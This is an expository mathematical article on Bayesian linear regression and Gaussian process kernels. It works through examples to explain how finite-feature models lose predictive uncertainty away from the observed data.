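# Gaussian process priors as infinite-feature models: uncertainty away from the data in finite Bayesian linear regression and in kernel methods

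## What is Bayesian linear regression, and what should it say away from the data?

Bayesian linear regression is a statistical method for fitting a curve to noisy measurements, which scientists use to predict one quantity from others. It is the simplest member of a family of models that includes the Gaussian process, in which the curve can have infinitely many adjustable parts. The method also produces an error bar at every point, including points where nobody has measured anything. The error bars matter most where observations are missing, because a reader has little else to go on there. How much they can be trusted there depends largely on the functions the method uses to build the curve.

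### Features and weights

The data are n pairs of numbers. Each pair has an input x, which the observer knows exactly, and an output y, which the observer measures with some error. Ting (2026), in *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy*, gives an example: the input is the spread of stellar speeds in a galaxy, the output is the mass of the galaxy's central black hole, and on logarithmic scales a straight line relates the two. The general model is

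y = f(x) + noise, with f(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + w_Mφ_M(x).

Each φ_j is a feature (also called a basis function), a function of the input that the modeller fixes in advance. Each w_j is a weight, an unknown coefficient that multiplies its feature. We can write the sum more compactly as f(x) = w·φ(x). The noise is the measurement error, which is independent for each observation and follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and noise variance σ².

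For a straight line, the features are 1 and x, and the weights are the intercept and the slope. Adding x² as a third feature gives a parabola. The model is still called linear because it is linear in the weights, so doubling every weight doubles the whole function, even when the function is curved. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in the textbook chapter *Regression*, point out that this holds as long as the features do not depend on the weights, and that this linearity allows an exact solution with pen and paper. A neural network adjusts its features during training, so it cannot be solved exactly in this way.

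Powers of x are global, with the drawback that changing the curve in one region changes it everywhere else. A common alternative is the Gaussian bump, exp(−(x−c)²/(2ℓ²)), which equals 1 at its centre c and falls towards zero over a distance set by its width ℓ. Bishop (2006) notes in *Linear Models for Regression* that, despite its name, the bump need not represent a probability, and that its height is unimportant because a weight multiplies it.

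### From prior to posterior

The oldest way to fit such a model is least squares, which picks the one set of weights whose predictions are closest to the observations. *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (Ober, 2022) shows that with many bump features, the least-squares curve can follow the noise and swing to extreme values outside the data. The fit also gives no measure of uncertainty about the weights.

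Bayesian linear regression represents the weights with a probability distribution. It starts from a prior, the distribution before seeing any data, which is usually a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix A⁻¹. The matrix A holds the prior precisions, or inverse variances. If A is diagonal with entries α₁, …, α_M, then weight j has prior variance 1/α_j, so a larger α_j holds the weight closer to zero. An astronomer could also use earlier studies to centre the prior elsewhere. For the black-hole relation, Ting suggests a prior slope centred near 4.

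Bayes' rule then multiplies the prior by the likelihood, the probability of the observed outputs for given weights. Stack the outputs into a vector y, and let Φ be the table with n rows and M columns whose row i holds the features at input x_i. Up to a constant, the logarithm of the product is

−|y − Φw|²/(2σ²) − wᵀAw/2.

This expression is quadratic in w, so the result is again a Gaussian. Expanding it gives a quadratic part −½wᵀ(A + ΦᵀΦ/σ²)w and a linear part wᵀΦᵀy/σ². A Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ has the corresponding parts −½wᵀΣ⁻¹w and wᵀΣ⁻¹μ. Matching the two yields the posterior, the distribution of the weights after the n observations:

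Σ = (A + ΦᵀΦ/σ²)⁻¹ and μ = ΣΦᵀy/σ².

The bracket adds the prior precision, A, to the precision contributed by the data, ΦᵀΦ/σ², which is the sum of φ(x_i)φ(x_i)ᵀ/σ² over the observations. An observation therefore constrains a weight only to the extent that the weight's feature is large at that input, and a noisy observation constrains it less than a precise one. Inverting the bracket gives Σ, whose diagonal entries are the variances of the individual weights and whose off-diagonal entries are the covariances between them. In the formula for μ, Φᵀy multiplies each output by the feature values at its input and sums over the observations, and Σ converts these sums into weights.

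Suppose a model has a single weight, and its only feature is the constant 1. The weight has prior mean 0 and prior variance 1, the noise variance is 0.1, and the one observation is 2. The prior contributes a precision of 1 and the observation a precision of 10, so the posterior variance is 1/11, or about 0.09, and the posterior mean is 20/11, or about 1.82. Ten observations that average 2 would bring the mean to 1.98 and the variance to about 0.01.

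Predictions follow directly. The predicted function value at a new input x is μ·φ(x), and the function variance, the model's variance for the noise-free value f(x), is

v(x) = φ(x)ᵀΣφ(x).

The variance v(x) is the sum, over every pair of weights, of their posterior covariance times the values of their two features at x. Uncertainty about a weight therefore affects the prediction at x only if that weight's feature is nonzero there. The error bar is a multiple of the standard deviation, which is the square root of v(x).

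The outputs y do not appear in Σ, so for a fixed prior and noise variance, the error bars depend on where the observations lie but not on their values. A poor fit does not widen them. (In practice, people often tune the prior and noise variance to the data, so the outputs affect the error bars indirectly.) Each observation also adds a nonnegative term to the precision. A new observation can therefore lower v(x) or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it anywhere, and v(x) never exceeds its prior value, φ(x)ᵀA⁻¹φ(x). Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025) analyze the same model in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* and find that v(x) eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/n when the inputs are drawn independently from one distribution.

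### Doubt about the function and noise in the measurement

A new measurement at x differs from the predicted value because the estimated function may be wrong and the instrument adds noise. These two errors are independent, so the variance of a new observation is the sum of their variances, v(x) + σ². The first term measures uncertainty about the function, called epistemic uncertainty, and the second measures the noise, called aleatoric uncertainty. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) uses Bayesian linear regression as a baseline and interprets the two terms this way.

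Suppose the function value at x has variance v(x) = 0.09 and the observation noise has variance σ² = 0.16. The standard deviation of the function value is 0.3, so its 95% interval extends 1.96 × 0.3 ≈ 0.59 either side of the prediction. The standard deviation of a new observation is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, so its 95% interval extends 0.98 either side. More data would shrink v(x) towards zero but leave σ² unchanged, because each new measurement would be as noisy as before.

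The boundary between signal and noise depends partly on the choice of model. *Week 3*, a set of Cambridge lecture notes on Bayesian regression, points out that a richer model can account for variation that a simpler one has to treat as noise. *Decoupled PFNs* (2026), a paper on neural networks that imitate Bayesian prediction, shows that the predictive distribution alone doesn't determine the split, because the same distribution is compatible with a continuum of divisions into signal and noise. Bayesian linear regression avoids this difficulty because the model includes σ² explicitly. From here on, "error bar" refers to v(x) alone unless the text mentions noise.

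### Calibrated and overconfident error bars

Error bars are calibrated when they contain the true value as often as their confidence level implies. For example, about 190 of 200 intervals at the 95% level should contain the true value. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, defines calibration in regression using such intervals and requires the stated and observed frequencies to match at every confidence level. It adds that calibration is no substitute for good predictions. A forecaster who always predicted the year's average temperature, with a suitably wide interval, would be calibrated but not very useful.

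A prediction is overconfident when its stated standard deviation is much smaller than its error. If a model predicts 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the true value is 1.5, the error is fifteen standard deviations, which is practically impossible under a Gaussian forecast.

The usual way to check predictive intervals is to count how many held-out observations fall inside them. Ting does this for stellar temperatures predicted from spectra and calls an interval "honest" if it passes. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration of Data-Driven Regression* (2025) treats coverage below the nominal level as a sign of overconfidence and coverage far above it as a sign of underconfidence, but warns that good average coverage does not guarantee good coverage at each point. This matters for predictions far from the data. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 test points lie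 near the observations and 50 lie far away. If the intervals contain 940 of the near points and 10 of the far ones, overall coverage is 95%, but coverage among the far points is 20%.

Noise can also hide overconfidence, because a test on real data compares predictions with noisy observations, not with the function itself. Suppose the noise variance σ² is 1, and a model reports a variance of v(x) = 0.0001 for the function value where its true error has variance 0.09. Its 95% intervals for new observations still contain about 94% of them, but its 95% intervals for the function value contain the true value only about 5% of the time.

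### A running example with five bumps

Most of the calculations that follow use one small model. It has a single input x and five Gaussian bumps as features, exp(−(x−c)²/(2ℓ²)), with width ℓ = 1 and centres c at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The weights have independent priors with mean 0 and variance 1, so A is the five-by-five identity matrix and Σ = (I + ΦᵀΦ/σ²)⁻¹.

At x = 0 the five features take the values 0.14, 0.61, 1, 0.61 and 0.14. If the weights are 0.5, −1, 2, 0 and 1, the function value there is 0.07 − 0.61 + 2 + 0 + 0.14 ≈ 1.6. Other weights drawn from the prior give other smooth curves with hills and valleys about as wide as the bumps. Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela (2005) use a model of the same type, also with unit prior variances, to illustrate their analysis in *Healing the Relevance Vector Machine through Augmentation*.

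In the region the bumps cover, such a model gives sensible error bars. Bishop fitted nine Gaussian bumps to 1, 2, 4 and then 25 noisy samples of a sine wave. The error bars were narrowest near the observations and shrank as he added more.

### What a user wants away from the data

Predictions far from every observation lack the evidence that makes nearby predictions good, so their error bars should widen with distance from the observations. The error bars cannot widen forever in every model, since v(x) never exceeds its prior value, but they should at least return to their prior width. Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela similarly say that uncertainty should be lowest where the training data lie.

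The straight line meets it. Put observations at x = −1, 0 and 1, with unit prior variances for intercept and slope and a noise variance of 1. The posterior precisions are then 1 + 3 = 4 for the intercept and 1 + 2 = 3 for the slope, and the function variance works out as

v(x) = 1/4 + x²/3.

The standard deviation is 0.5 in the middle of the data, 1.8 at x = 3 and 5.8 at x = 10. It grows because an error in the slope has a larger effect on predictions farther from the centre. This widening comes from the feature x, which grows without limit. No term in the formula for v(x) measures distance from the data, and with other features a finite model can become more certain farther away.

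Wide error bars in unexplored regions have practical uses. Ober mentions autonomous driving, where a vehicle should act differently if its vision system's predictions of what is ahead are uncertain. Bayesian optimization, a method for finding the best input in few trials, depends on error bars even more directly because it uses a model of past results to choose each new trial. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes using the model to score every candidate, then running the experiment with the highest score. The score has to balance exploiting promising regions against exploring poorly understood ones. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026), a review of automated laboratories, stresses that this balance depends on how the model represents uncertainty, and that a poorly matched model can waste experiments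 on regions that only appear uncertain.

Overconfidence causes the reverse mistake. Suppose a laboratory next tests the candidate material with the highest score, where the score is the predicted quality plus two standard deviations. A candidate close to earlier experiments has a predicted quality of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so it scores 1.2. A candidate far from all of them has a predicted quality of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so it scores 2 and the laboratory tests it next. If the model is overconfident far from the data and gives the second candidate a standard deviation of 0.05, its score drops to 0.1. The laboratory then stays close to what it has already tried and doesn't make the measurement that could have exposed the error.

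## How does a Gaussian prior over weights become a kernel?

A prior over weights is hard to judge directly. Few people have an opinion about the coefficient of a bump centred at −1, but a chemist may well have one about how closely two similar materials should agree in quality. *Gaussian Process Priors*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, notes that people often have ideas about whether a function is smooth, periodic or fast-varying, while the parameters mean little to them. A Gaussian prior over the weights already determines the covariance between the function values at any two inputs. A model written in terms of these covariances gives the same predictions and error bars as the weight-based model, and it does not need the number of features to be finite.

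### From weights to function values

Let the weights w have the prior N(0, S), where the covariance matrix S is A⁻¹ in the earlier notation. The function value at an input x is φ(x)·w, so the vector of values at any n inputs is f = Φw, where row i of Φ holds the features of x_i. The entries of f are linear combinations of the same jointly Gaussian weights, so they are jointly Gaussian too, for any choice and number of inputs.

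A Gaussian needs only a mean and a covariance. The mean of f is Φ times the mean of w, which is zero. The covariance between two function values is

k(x, x') = E[f(x)f(x')] = E[φ(x)ᵀw wᵀφ(x')] = φ(x)ᵀSφ(x').

The last step moves the features outside the expectation, because they are fixed functions, and uses E[wwᵀ] = S. The function k is the kernel, also called the covariance function. If the weights are independent with prior variances S₁₁, …, S_MM, the kernel is Σⱼ S_jj φ_j(x)φ_j(x'). Two function values therefore covary strongly when the same features are large at both inputs, because both values depend on the same uncertain weights. A prior with nonzero mean u would give the function a mean of u·φ(x) without changing the kernel.

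For a straight line with unit priors on intercept and slope, the features are 1 and x and the kernel is

k(x, x') = 1 + xx'.

The prior variance at x is k(x, x) = 1 + x². The function values at x = 1 and x = 10 have covariance 11 and variances 2 and 101, so their correlation is about 0.77. The values at −1 and 1 have covariance 1 − 1 = 0, because the shared intercept contributes 1 and the slope, which moves the two values in opposite directions, contributes −1.

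The five-bump model gives a kernel with a different shape. At x = 0 the prior variance is the sum of the squared feature values, 0.02 + 0.37 + 1 + 0.37 + 0.02 ≈ 1.77. The covariance between f(0) and f(1) is about 1.38 and their correlation is about 0.78, mostly because the bumps centred at 0 and 1 are large at both inputs.

### The Gaussian process

*Regression* defines a Gaussian process as a set of random variables, any finite number of which are jointly Gaussian. Here the variables are the function values f(x), one for every possible input x, so a Gaussian process is a distribution over functions. Its mean function and kernel specify it completely. Bayesian linear regression with a Gaussian prior is one example, as proved above.

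The definition requires the distributions for different sets of inputs to agree. For example, the joint distribution of f(1) and f(2) must be the same whether or not f(3) is included. A kernel guarantees this because adding an input adds a row and a column to the covariance matrix without changing the existing entries. *Regression* points out that a function giving the entries of the inverse covariance matrix would not guarantee this, since inverting a larger matrix generally changes the existing entries.

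For n inputs, the kernel matrix K is the n by n matrix with entries k(x_i, x_j). We can draw a random function's values at those inputs by sampling once from N(0, K), without sampling any weights. We can therefore start with a kernel instead of features, but not every function of two inputs is a valid kernel. For any coefficients c₁, …, c_n, the sum c₁f(x₁) + … + c_nf(x_n) has variance cᵀKc, which cannot be negative. A symmetric matrix K is called positive semidefinite if cᵀKc ≥ 0 for every c. Its eigenvalues cannot be negative either, because an eigenvector v with eigenvalue λ satisfies vᵀKv = λ|v|². A function is a valid kernel if it is symmetric and produces a positive semidefinite matrix for every finite set of inputs.

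The condition excludes some choices that look reasonable. Suppose a prior gives every function value variance 1, with correlation 0.9 between values one unit apart and 0 between values two units apart. Then 2f(0) − 3f(1) + 2f(2) would have variance 4 + 9 + 4 − 21.6 = −4.6, but a variance cannot be negative. f(0) and f(2) cannot both be so strongly correlated with f(1) and uncorrelated with each other. Some researchers have made this mistake in practice by proposing a "sigmoid kernel", tanh(a + b x·x'), which is never positive semidefinite, as Rasmussen and Williams (2006) note in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*. Conversely, a Gaussian process exists for every valid kernel and every mean function, by a theorem that Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025) cite in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*.

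A kernel matrix may have zero eigenvalues. For example, every straight line satisfies f(−1) − 2f(0) + f(1) = 0, so the straight-line model's kernel matrix for the inputs −1, 0 and 1 has an eigenvalue of zero.

### Prediction without weights

Each observed output is a function value plus independent noise. The noise adds σ² to the variance of each output and nothing to the covariance between different outputs, so the vector of outputs y has covariance matrix K + σ²I. The column vector k(x) contains the n covariances between f(x) and the function values at the observed inputs. These are also the covariances between f(x) and the outputs, because the noise doesn't change them. Since f(x) and y are jointly Gaussian, prediction means finding the conditional distribution of f(x) given y.

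Split the unknown value into two parts, f(x) = aᵀy + r, with a = (K + σ²I)⁻¹k(x). This choice of a makes the remainder r uncorrelated with the outputs, because the covariance between r and y is

k(x) − (K + σ²I)a = k(x) − k(x) = 0.

Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so knowing y leaves the distribution of r unchanged. Once the outputs are known, aᵀy is simply a number, and all the remaining uncertainty is in r. The posterior mean of f(x) is therefore

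k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y.

The variances of the two independent parts add up to the prior variance k(x, x), and the variance of aᵀy is aᵀ(K + σ²I)a = k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k(x). Subtracting gives the variance of r, which is the function variance:

v(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k(x).

We can check this on the model with a single constant feature. If its weight has prior variance 1, the kernel is k = 1 everywhere. One observation of 2 with noise variance 0.1 then gives a posterior mean of 2/1.1 ≈ 1.82 and a posterior variance of 1 − 1/1.1 = 1/11, matching the earlier weight calculation.

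The predicted mean can also be written as α₁k(x, x₁) + … + α_nk(x, x_n), where α = (K + σ²I)⁻¹y. This is a weighted sum of n kernel functions, one for each observation, however many features the kernel represents. Kernel ridge regression fits a function by penalized least squares and assumes no prior distribution. Kanagawa and colleagues show that it produces the same curve when its penalty constant equals the noise variance σ² divided by n.

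### Why the two routes agree

Both derivations start from the same prior and the same noise, so probability theory alone guarantees the same answer. The algebra is still worth seeing, because it shows where the number of features drops out. It rests on a matrix inversion identity, often named after Woodbury:

(S⁻¹ + ΦᵀΦ/σ²)⁻¹ = S − SΦᵀ(ΦSΦᵀ + σ²I)⁻¹ΦS.

The left side is Σ, the posterior covariance of the weights. To check the identity, write C for ΦSΦᵀ + σ²I and multiply the right side by S⁻¹ + ΦᵀΦ/σ². The product is

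I − ΦᵀC⁻¹ΦS + Φᵀ(I − ΦSΦᵀC⁻¹)ΦS/σ².

Since ΦSΦᵀ = C − σ²I, the bracket equals σ²C⁻¹. The last term is then ΦᵀC⁻¹ΦS, which cancels the middle one and leaves I.

Multiplying the identity by φ(x)ᵀ on the left and φ(x) on the right turns its left side into φ(x)ᵀΣφ(x), the weight formula for the function variance v(x). On the right side, features appear only in products with S between them, and each product consists of kernel values: φ(x)ᵀSφ(x) = k(x, x), ΦSφ(x) = k(x) and ΦSΦᵀ = K. The right side is therefore the kernel formula for v(x).

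The means agree for a similar reason. Multiplying out gives (S⁻¹ + ΦᵀΦ/σ²)SΦᵀ = ΦᵀC/σ². Multiplying this by Σ on the left and C⁻¹ on the right gives SΦᵀC⁻¹ = ΣΦᵀ/σ². The prediction from the weights, φ(x)ᵀΣΦᵀy/σ², therefore equals φ(x)ᵀSΦᵀC⁻¹y, which is the kernel prediction k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y.

*Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (Grasselli, Chong and colleagues, 2025) uses the same identity to connect error-bar formulas from different chemistry and materials science papers. It also cautions readers about the role of the regularizer, the term added to the matrix before inverting it. Without this term, ΦΦᵀ has no inverse when there are more observations than features, and ΦᵀΦ has none when there are fewer. With a positive noise variance and a proper prior over the weights, both regularized matrices are invertible, so either route can be used.

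### What each route costs

The weight route builds the M by M matrix ΦᵀΦ, which takes about nM² operations, and inverts a matrix of the same size, which takes about M³. The kernel route fills in an n by n matrix and factorizes it, and the factorization takes about n³ operations. With 10,000 observations and 100 features, the weight route needs about 10⁸ operations and the kernel route about 10¹². With 100 observations and 10,000 features, the weight route needs about 10¹² and the kernel route's factorization only about 10⁶. Murray and Onken's Edinburgh lecture notes, *Gaussian Processes and Kernels*, therefore recommend ordinary Bayesian linear regression unless there are more features than data points. They also warn that, because K has n² entries, memory may run out before the computation becomes too slow. The robot-arm data in *Regression* have 44,484 training cases, so K has about two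 billion entries and fills 16 gigabytes at standard precision. The chapter instead reports results from an approximation based on 4,096 cases.

An n by n matrix is enough because n observations can constrain at most n combinations of the weights. All other combinations keep their prior distribution, and the kernel formula includes their variance through k(x, x) without listing them.

The kernel saves computation only if we can compute k(x, x') without summing M products. For example, expanding the polynomial kernel (x·x')^p for inputs with two components and p = 2 gives three features, x₁², x₂² and √2x₁x₂. For inputs with 100 components and p = 5, the expansion has about 92 million features, but computing the kernel directly takes only a hundred multiplications and a fifth power.

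The number of features can then go to infinity. The weight route breaks down here, since it would have to store and invert a matrix with infinitely many rows. The kernel route requires only that the sum defining k(x, x') converge. Take the powers 1, x, x², x³, … as features, and give the weight of x^j the prior variance 1/j!. The kernel is

k(x, x') = 1 + xx' + (xx')²/2! + (xx')³/3! + … = exp(xx').

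The first two terms of the series for exp(xx′) form the straight-line kernel. With the full kernel, the prior variance at x = 0.5 is exp(0.25) ≈ 1.28. One observation at x = 1 with noise variance 0.1 lowers it by exp(0.5)²/(exp(1) + 0.1) ≈ 0.96, to about 0.32. This calculation is exact for infinitely many unknown weights, but it inverts only a 1 × 1 matrix. The sum is finite because the weights have prior variances 1/j!. If they all had unit variance, the sum would diverge at x = 1 and the model would have no finite prior variance there. A similar construction with bumps in place of powers produces the squared-exponential kernel.

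### A straight line calculated both ways

We return to the line with unit priors on intercept and slope. With noise variance 0.1 and one observation each at x = −1 and x = 1, we want the function variance at x = 10.

By the weight route, the two rows of Φ are (1, −1) and (1, 1), so ΦᵀΦ is 2I. The posterior precision matrix is I + 2I/0.1 = 21I, which means that intercept and slope each have posterior variance 1/21 and are uncorrelated. At x = 10 the features are 1 and 10, and

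v(10) = (1² + 10²)/21 = 101/21 ≈ 4.81.

By the kernel route, the observed inputs have k(−1, −1) = k(1, 1) = 2 and k(−1, 1) = 0, so K + σ²I = 2.1I. The covariances between f(10) and the two observed values are 1 − 10 = −9 and 1 + 10 = 11, and the prior variance is 1 + 100 = 101. Hence

v(10) = 101 − (81 + 121)/2.1 = 101 − 96.19 ≈ 4.81.

The last line equals 2121/21 − 2020/21 = 101/21, so the agreement is exact. The observations reduce the standard deviation from 10.05 to 2.19.

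The two routes also give the same predictive mean. If the outputs are 0 at x = −1 and 2 at x = 1, the weight route gives an intercept and a slope of 20/21 each, so it predicts 220/21 ≈ 10.48 at x = 10. The kernel route gives (−9 × 0 + 11 × 2)/2.1 ≈ 10.48. Both predictions are slightly below 11, the value at x = 10 of the line through the two points, because the prior pulls them towards zero.

Here both matrices are two-by-two. With a thousand observations, the weight calculation would still use a two-by-two matrix, while the kernel calculation would need a thousand-by-thousand matrix to get the same answer.

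### Two facts about the error bars

The kernel formula writes the function variance as the prior variance minus a correction. The matrix K + σ²I has only positive eigenvalues, since K has none below zero and the noise adds σ² to each. Its inverse does too, so the correction k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k(x) is never negative, and

v(x) ≤ k(x, x).

The posterior variance at x equals the prior variance k(x, x) exactly when k(x) = 0, that is, when f(x) has no prior covariance with any of the observed function values. Where k(x, x) is small, the error bars are small before the first measurement and stay small whatever the measurements are. In the straight-line model, the upper bound k(x, x) is 1 + x², which grows without limit, so it does not force the error bars to be small far from the data.

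The second fact is that v(x) does not depend on the outputs y, as the weight formula already showed. In the two-observation example, changing the outputs from 0 and 2 to 100 and −300 would change the predicted mean but leave the variance at x = 10 at 4.81, even though a slope of −200 is extremely unlikely under a prior with a standard deviation of 1.

The outputs affect the error bars only if they are used to tune the kernel and the noise variance. This is usually done by maximizing the marginal likelihood, the probability density of the observed outputs under the prior. Ober writes out its logarithm for a finite-feature model. One term rewards a prior that fits the outputs, and another penalizes a prior that spreads its probability over too many functions. Both terms depend on the matrix K + σ²I, but only the first depends on the outputs. If every output is multiplied by 10, re-tuning the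 kernel's overall scale and the noise variance multiplies both by 100 and makes the error bars ten times as wide. Tuning can therefore correct error bars that are wrong by the same factor everywhere, but it is not a reliable safeguard because, as Murray and Onken stress, maximizing the marginal likelihood can overfit.

The error bar can also be interpreted without probability. With unit priors, the norm of a function is the length of the shortest weight vector that produces it. Kanagawa and colleagues show that, for noise-free observations, the posterior standard deviation at x is the largest possible prediction error at x for any function of norm 1. The largest possible error is proportional to the norm, so for a function of norm 5 it is five times this standard deviation. The error bar is therefore reliable only if the true function's norm is of ordinary size for the chosen kernel.

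### From a kernel back to features

Every set of features with a Gaussian prior over its weights yields a kernel, and conversely, every valid kernel is an inner product of features. For a finite set of inputs, the converse follows from the eigendecomposition of the positive semidefinite kernel matrix, K = Σ_j λ_ju_ju_jᵀ, with eigenvectors u_j and eigenvalues λ_j ≥ 0. The vectors √λ_j u_j serve as features whose weights have unit prior variances. The square roots are real because K has no negative eigenvalues, which is also the condition for K to be a covariance matrix.

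Mercer's theorem extends this from matrices to functions. For a continuous kernel on a closed and bounded region,

k(x, x') = λ₁φ₁(x)φ₁(x') + λ₂φ₂(x)φ₂(x') + …,

where the functions φ_j play the part of the eigenvectors and the λ_j are positive. The list may be finite or infinite. The Gaussian process itself is then the sum of the features √λ_j φ_j, each multiplied by an independent weight with mean 0 and variance 1, so it is Bayesian linear regression again with a possibly infinite list of features.

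Kanagawa and colleagues illustrate the expansion with Brownian motion, the random path of a diffusing particle. On the interval from 0 to 1, its kernel is the smaller of x and x'. The eigenfunctions are the sine waves √2 sin((j − ½)πx), with eigenvalues 1/((j − ½)²π²). The first wave accounts for 81% of the prior variance averaged over the interval and the first ten account for 98%, but reproducing the kernel exactly requires all of them. The Moore–Aronszajn theorem is more general and provides features even for kernels on non-numerical inputs, such as strings or graphs. There the feature of an input x is the function k(·, x), the kernel with one argument held at x.

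A kernel does not determine its features uniquely. The straight-line kernel 1 + xx' comes from the features 1 and x, but also from (1 + x)/√2 and (1 − x)/√2, since

½(1 + x)(1 + x') + ½(1 − x)(1 − x') = 1 + xx'.

Even the number of features can differ for the same kernel. Rasmussen and Williams show that the quadratic kernel (x·x')² for two-component inputs, with its three features above, also arises from the four features x₁x₁, x₁x₂, x₂x₁ and x₂x₂. The eigenfunctions in Mercer's theorem depend on the weight given to each part of the input region, so a different weighting produces a different list of features for the same kernel.

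These choices do not affect predictions or error bars, because the formulas for both involve only the kernel. The kernel does determine the smallest number of features that can reproduce it. Regression on M features gives a kernel matrix of rank at most M, however many inputs it covers, and such a kernel is called degenerate. The kernels exp(xx') and min(x, x') are not degenerate, so no finite list of features reproduces either of them.

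## Why does a model with finitely many features run out of uncertainty?

Finite models can lose their uncertainty far from the data in more than one way. Bump-shaped features fade to zero away from their centres, and so does the prior variance. Enough observations in one place can also determine all M weights, and therefore the function everywhere else. Features that grow with distance, such as x, do give widening error bars, but how fast they widen depends on the features' shape. These effects have different remedies, so we treat them separately.

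### Bumps fade away from their centres

In the five-bump model the prior variance, which is the sum of the squared features, falls very quickly beyond the last centre at x = 2:

| x | Prior variance | Prior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.772 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1.386 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 0.386 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.00012 | 0.011 |

Observations can only lower these values, so no data set can leave a standard deviation above 0.011 at x = 5. The nearest bump has a height of only exp(−4.5) ≈ 0.011 there. For the function to reach 1 at x = 5, that bump's weight would have to be about 90, which is 90 prior standard deviations from zero.

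Increasing the prior variance of the weights does not solve the problem, because it scales the whole column by the same factor. Raising the standard deviation at x = 5 to 1 would require multiplying the variance by about 8,100, and the standard deviation at x = 0 would then be about 120.

Bortolussi, in *Statistical Machine Learning Gaussian Processes*, points out that any model whose features vanish at large inputs must predict values near zero there, with high confidence. Bishop, in *Bayesian Linear Regression*, calls this confidence generally undesirable and recommends Gaussian processes to avoid it.

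Placing bumps on the training inputs, a common design, makes the problem worse. The relevance vector machine, a regression method that discards most of its features during training, usually does this, so its prior has almost no variation away from those inputs. Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela, who study this design, remark that it is odd to expect a function to be flat in a region just because nobody has collected data there.

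This effect depends on the distance from the centres of the bumps, not from the data. After a single observation at x = −2 with noise variance 0.1, the standard deviation at x = 2 is still 1.18, practically its prior value, because a bump sits there and the observation contains almost no information about that bump's weight. At x = 5 the standard deviation is 0.011, as it was before the observation.

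One remedy is therefore to put bumps everywhere predictions might be needed. With 21 bumps at −10, −9, …, 10, the prior variance is about 1.77 everywhere between −7 and 7. Bortolussi describes the unbounded version, which divides the whole space into bounded cells and gives each cell its own finite set of local features, so that the variance is the same at every point. This requires infinitely many features, which Bortolussi calls impractical to work with directly. Even on a bounded region, the number of bumps rises steeply with the number of input variables. A grid with 21 centres per variable needs 9,261 bumps for three variables and about 17 trillion for ten.

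### M values can fix the whole function

Even when features cover the region, the function can take only a limited number of independent values. Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela explain this by imagining a random function drawn from a model whose kernel has rank M, one value at a time, with each value conditional on those already drawn. The first M values can vary considerably, but after that every value is essentially determined.

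We can carry this out for the five-bump model. Draw the values at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, in that order. The first has a standard deviation of 1.18. The next four have conditional standard deviations of 0.74, 0.60, 0.54 and 0.33. The five values now give five linear equations for the five weights, and the equations have exactly one solution. Every other function value follows from it. At x = 3, for example,

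f(3) ≈ 0.95 f(2) − 0.66 f(1) + 0.40 f(0) − 0.21 f(−1) + 0.08 f(−2).

The standard deviation at x = 3 was 0.62 before the first draw and is now exactly zero, although we have not observed the function there. *Regression* expresses the same fact in terms of matrices: when there are more inputs than features, the joint Gaussian distribution of the function values is singular.

Noise delays this result but does not prevent it. Put n/5 observations at each of the five inputs. The average observation at each input then estimates the function value with error variance 5σ²/n. Substituting the five averages into the formula for f(3) gives an estimate whose error variance is the sum of the squared coefficients, about 1.55, times 5σ²/n. The posterior mean has the smallest average squared error of any estimate, so

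v(3) ≤ 7.7σ²/n.

With a noise variance of 0.1 and 1,000 observations, the standard deviation at x = 3 is at most 0.028.

The argument works for any finite set of features, provided that the design has full rank, meaning that the observed inputs are varied enough to determine every weight. Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of ΦᵀΦ/n, which is positive for a full-rank design and stays the same if we repeat the design. The posterior precision matrix A + ΦᵀΦ/σ² then has no eigenvalue below nλ/σ². Its inverse, Σ, has none above σ²/(nλ), and therefore

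v(x) ≤ σ²|φ(x)|²/(nλ).

This bound holds at every x, however far x is from the observations. The features at x affect the constant, but the variance still falls at least as fast as 1/n.

Williams, Qazaz and colleagues prove in *On the Relationship between Bayesian Error Bars and the Input Data Density* that the average function variance at the observed inputs is at most σ²M/n. The sum of v(x_i) over the observations is the trace of ΣΦᵀΦ. Since ΦᵀΦ/σ² = Σ⁻¹ − A, this trace equals σ²(M − tr ΣA), which is at most σ²M. Dividing by n gives the bound. With five features, 1,000 observations and a noise variance of 0.1, the average is at most 0.0005.

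Rasmussen and Williams show what changes with infinitely many features by expanding the kernel in Mercer eigenfunctions and deriving a lower bound on the error averaged over the input distribution. Each eigenfunction whose eigenvalue is well above σ²/n adds about σ²/n to the bound. A model with M features has at most M such terms, so once all its nonzero eigenvalues are well above σ²/n, the bound falls as 1/n. An infinite model has infinitely many smaller eigenvalues, and more of them exceed σ²/n as n grows, so the average error falls more slowly than 1/n.

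### How soon the uncertainty runs out

The 1/n law may not matter until n is very large. For example, we can keep the same five bumps and the same noise variance of 0.1, but place all the observations in the left half of the region, with 20 each at −2, −1.5, −1, −0.5 and 0. This design also has full rank, so the inputs determine the five weights. The standard deviation is at most 0.07 at the observed inputs, but it is still about 0.87 at x = 2.

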